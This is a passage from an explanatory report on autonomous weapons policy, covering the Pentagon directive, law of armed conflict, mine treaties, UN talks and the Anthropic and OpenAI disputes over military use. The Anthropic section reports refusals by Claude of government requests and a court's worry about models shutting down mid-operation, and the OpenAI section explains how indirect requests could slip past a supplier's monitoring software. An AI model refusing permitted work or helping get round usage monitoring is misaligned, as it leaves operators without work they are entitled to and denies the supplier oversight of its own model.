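But the old sentence gave engineers a specific behaviour, accidental searching, to prevent and test for. Now they have a general duty to minimise failures, which the directive defines to include jamming and degraded communications. The directive adds that minimising does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets".

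A second general rule, kept from 2012, requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time that matches the commander's intentions, and the 2023 version adds a geographic area. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get more input from its operator. If the link is down, it can only end the attack. However, a drone still within its permitted time and area may continue without the link.

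### Pressure for a new directive in 2026

President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026. His memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards, according to CSIS. One of its aims was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would reduce the danger to American troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

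The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, though it could have issued one privately, as it did in April with its doctrine on targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter of that doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

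A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change in many cases without violating the 2023 directive.

The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission includes building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If many of those weapons can choose their own targets, the two-stage review could delay them, and officials will have a reason to widen the exemptions or grant more waivers.

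### Legal judgements before launch

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but the law of armed conflict binds American forces whatever the directive contains. Two of its rules, discussed in the section on the Gulf data centres, are distinction, which requires forces to attack only military objectives, and proportionality, which prohibits them from causing civilian harm that is excessive for the expected military advantage.

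People who plan an attack must also take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the duties of verification and choice on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a commander does not meet these duties simply by buying accurate software.

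People can make many of these judgements before launch. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building that planners chose days earlier. The legal test is what information was reasonably available to the planners at the time, so a careful decision does not become unlawful because a bus arrives unexpectedly at the target.

But the decision covers only the circumstances the planners considered. Suppose a fuel depot has two guards at three in the morning and forty civilian workers at nine. Planners might reasonably accept an attack at three. If the drone instead circles out of contact for six hours and attacks at nine, it would carry out a strike that nobody had assessed.

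The size of the search area also matters. The 1977 protocol forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. A commander who lets drones attack any military vehicle in a city district comes close to doing this. The risk to civilians differs from street to street, and an average estimate could hide the danger of striking a vehicle parked outside a clinic. In open desert, a single judgement can reasonably cover a much larger area.

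The duty to cancel is harder to apply to a weapon without a link. On one reading, nothing new can become apparent to anyone, so the duty never arises. On a stricter reading, the planners' earlier choice of weapon also counts as a precaution. Choosing a weapon without a link may then have been unlawful if they could have used one with a dependable link and a late check would probably have spared civilians.

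States have long used artillery and cruise missiles, which suggests that losing contact with a weapon is not unlawful in itself. But a person has normally chosen the place or object those weapons are sent to, so the comparison is a stronger argument for the legality of terminal guidance than for that of a drone that searches for targets.

### Mines that had to become harmless

In 1907 governments meeting at The Hague restricted the use of drifting mines, which nobody could call back. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War had gone on sinking Chinese ships after the fighting ended. The new convention banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they missed.

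The rule does not require anyone to approve the ship that a mine strikes. Instead it limits how long the mine can remain dangerous after control ends, and an engineer can test whether a mine complies. (Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, although a mine also attacks without a person choosing the target at that moment.)

An hour would be far too long for most drones. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour would go 50 times as far in that time as a mine drifting at two kilometres an hour. To stay within the mine's two kilometres, the drone would need a limit of 72 seconds. A modern rule therefore needs to limit distance as well as time.

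The convention also had large gaps. An anchored mine could stay live for years if its cable held. The convention applied only when every state in a war had joined it, and Russia had not, so it did not formally bind the countries fighting the First World War.

A 1996 protocol on landmines sets more exact limits. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, at least 90 per cent of them must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup mechanism must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

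States could write a similar rule for drones that search for targets, for example that no more than one in 1,000 may still be able to attack five minutes after its permission ends. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the drones meet the rule, but they could use dummy warheads and reuse the drones. The rule would not make a drone choose its targets better during those five minutes.

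### The UN weapons talks

The landmine protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and a group of government experts has led the discussions since 2017. In its 2023 report, the group agreed on measures such as limiting a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its use. Member states then told the group to draft elements of an agreement for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, without deciding whether that agreement would be legally binding.

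More than 120 states have supported a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, with Austria among the leaders. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments and argued that existing law is enough. Russia also opposes a new treaty. In November 2025 both countries voted against a General Assembly committee resolution on these weapons that 156 states supported. India has called a binding treaty premature.

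China has supported a ban, but with a very narrow definition. It calls weapons unacceptable only if they are lethal, act without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. A drone that searches for targets but has an off switch would not meet this definition, so the ban would not affect many of the weapons that armies are likely to want.

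The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and any that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and use only where civilians are absent. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off. Jamming can block this human control, but limits stored on board can continue to work if the weapon's clock and navigation do.

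The conference works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. A new protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states had consented to it, so no binding treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force at the end of 2026, whatever the conference decided in November.

### Nuclear weapons and letters of last resort

On 16 November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, and it gave neither country a means to inspect the other's systems.

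It also covers only the final decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment, to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. The word "informing" matters because software could wrongly report a hundred incoming missiles to a president with ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, but on false information and with little time to discover the error. The Patriot crew was in a similar position in 2003, though the possible consequences here are far worse.

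Britain has arranged for a person to decide on nuclear retaliation even if nobody in government survives. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that no other authority can give orders. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so their contents remain secret. According to published accounts, the prime minister's likely options are to order the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or to place the submarine under an ally's command.

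The letters are orders prepositioned for use if the chain of command breaks. They effectively expire when the next prime minister replaces them. Unlike a drone's instructions, they go to people who can judge whether the conditions for opening them have really been met. If the letter leaves the choice to the commander, it delegates even the main decision, but to a human.

A letter has the weakness of any order written in advance, because the prime minister cannot know who will have attacked or whether retaliation would still achieve anything. A submarine's crew may also struggle to tell a destroyed government from a failed radio, but they can wait, listen and compare several signs because the submarine is hidden and does not have to act within minutes. An interceptor battery does not have that time, so the letters are a poor model for air defence. They suit rare, irreversible decisions that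 can wait for hours.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also write limits. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government. That September, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises Anthropic's court petition. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

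In January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to vendors generally, requiring them to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused, and in March he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations restricted military contractors' use of Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's main argument against autonomous weapons is that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in them. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical for national defence. At about the same time, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The immediate disagreement was therefore more about whether a supplier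 could forbid the use of Claude in such weapons than about using it in them now.

In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology official, said that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan account of the interview. He argued that a product is a risk to the supply chain if contractors cannot use it for what the military needs. The restrictions he described are wider than the two in Anthropic's petition, and he may have been referring to the company's earlier or general terms. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in the same article.

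The courts have ruled differently under the two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling still allows the military to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of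 Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two judges described risks that a planner would treat differently. Staff can plan around a restriction they know beforehand, as they would a missile's range, by assigning the forbidden task to something else. A refusal in the middle of an operation is more like a communications link failing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic later resolved them. Such refusals are better evidence for the Pentagon's concern than known restrictions are, because a model may apply even a clear rule too broadly.

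Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Michael said the same day that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

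### OpenAI's cloud-only terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, while Anthropic's talks were collapsing. OpenAI says in its published account that its models may not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. But it accepted use for all lawful purposes, and it relies partly on where the models run to enforce these limits. They run in the cloud with safety software that OpenAI operates, not on edge devices, where the company thought they might be used for autonomous lethal weapons.

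OpenAI's published contract wording forbids using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later, looser directive should not weaken it. But because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, the clause alone forbids much less than it may seem to, and the cloud-only rule is the more important protection.

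That rule does stop a model from choosing a target for a drone that has lost every link, because the drone cannot reach a distant data centre. Large language models would not fit on a small drone anyway, as the memory figures in the section on Ukraine showed. The restriction matters more for forward nodes, which could hold a capable model and send its decisions to many drones by local radio.

It does not keep a remote model out of a weapon's decisions while the link works. In the earlier example, sending a photograph to a distant computer and getting an answer took less than a second, so a drone could send an image and attack whatever the answer identified. A remote model could also write a target list that staff load before launch, or label the pictures that engineers use to train a small recognition model. The small model could then choose targets on board long after the connection to the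 cloud had ended.

Preventing these uses depends on the contract's other terms and on OpenAI's ability to detect such uses. Its software could probably recognise a request to pick a target from a live picture, but it would have more difficulty with a request to label 10,000 pictures of trucks, because the labels could be used for an intelligence report or a weapon.

Central hosting also gives the supplier more power over the customer. A company that runs the model can block requests, change the safety software or end the service. OpenAI regards some of this control as a safeguard, but for a headquarters in combat it would be another way to lose access to the model. Ukraine's experience with Starshield showed how quickly a change to a service can ground equipment that depends on it, though the source of that change is disputed.

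Keeping the model on the military's own servers reduces this danger. In the Anthropic case, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A military customer can partly address that concern by testing each update before installing it and keeping the previous version.

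But a model that keeps working without its supplier can also be used in ways the supplier has forbidden, and the supplier would not see it. A contract can require records and later inspections, although these would reveal misuse only after it had happened. The military and the supplier therefore have to agree before delivery on who may inspect the records, which tasks continue if they disagree, and how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing support. The military also needs a second model that its staff have already tested on those tasks, preferably from a supplier whose terms allow them.
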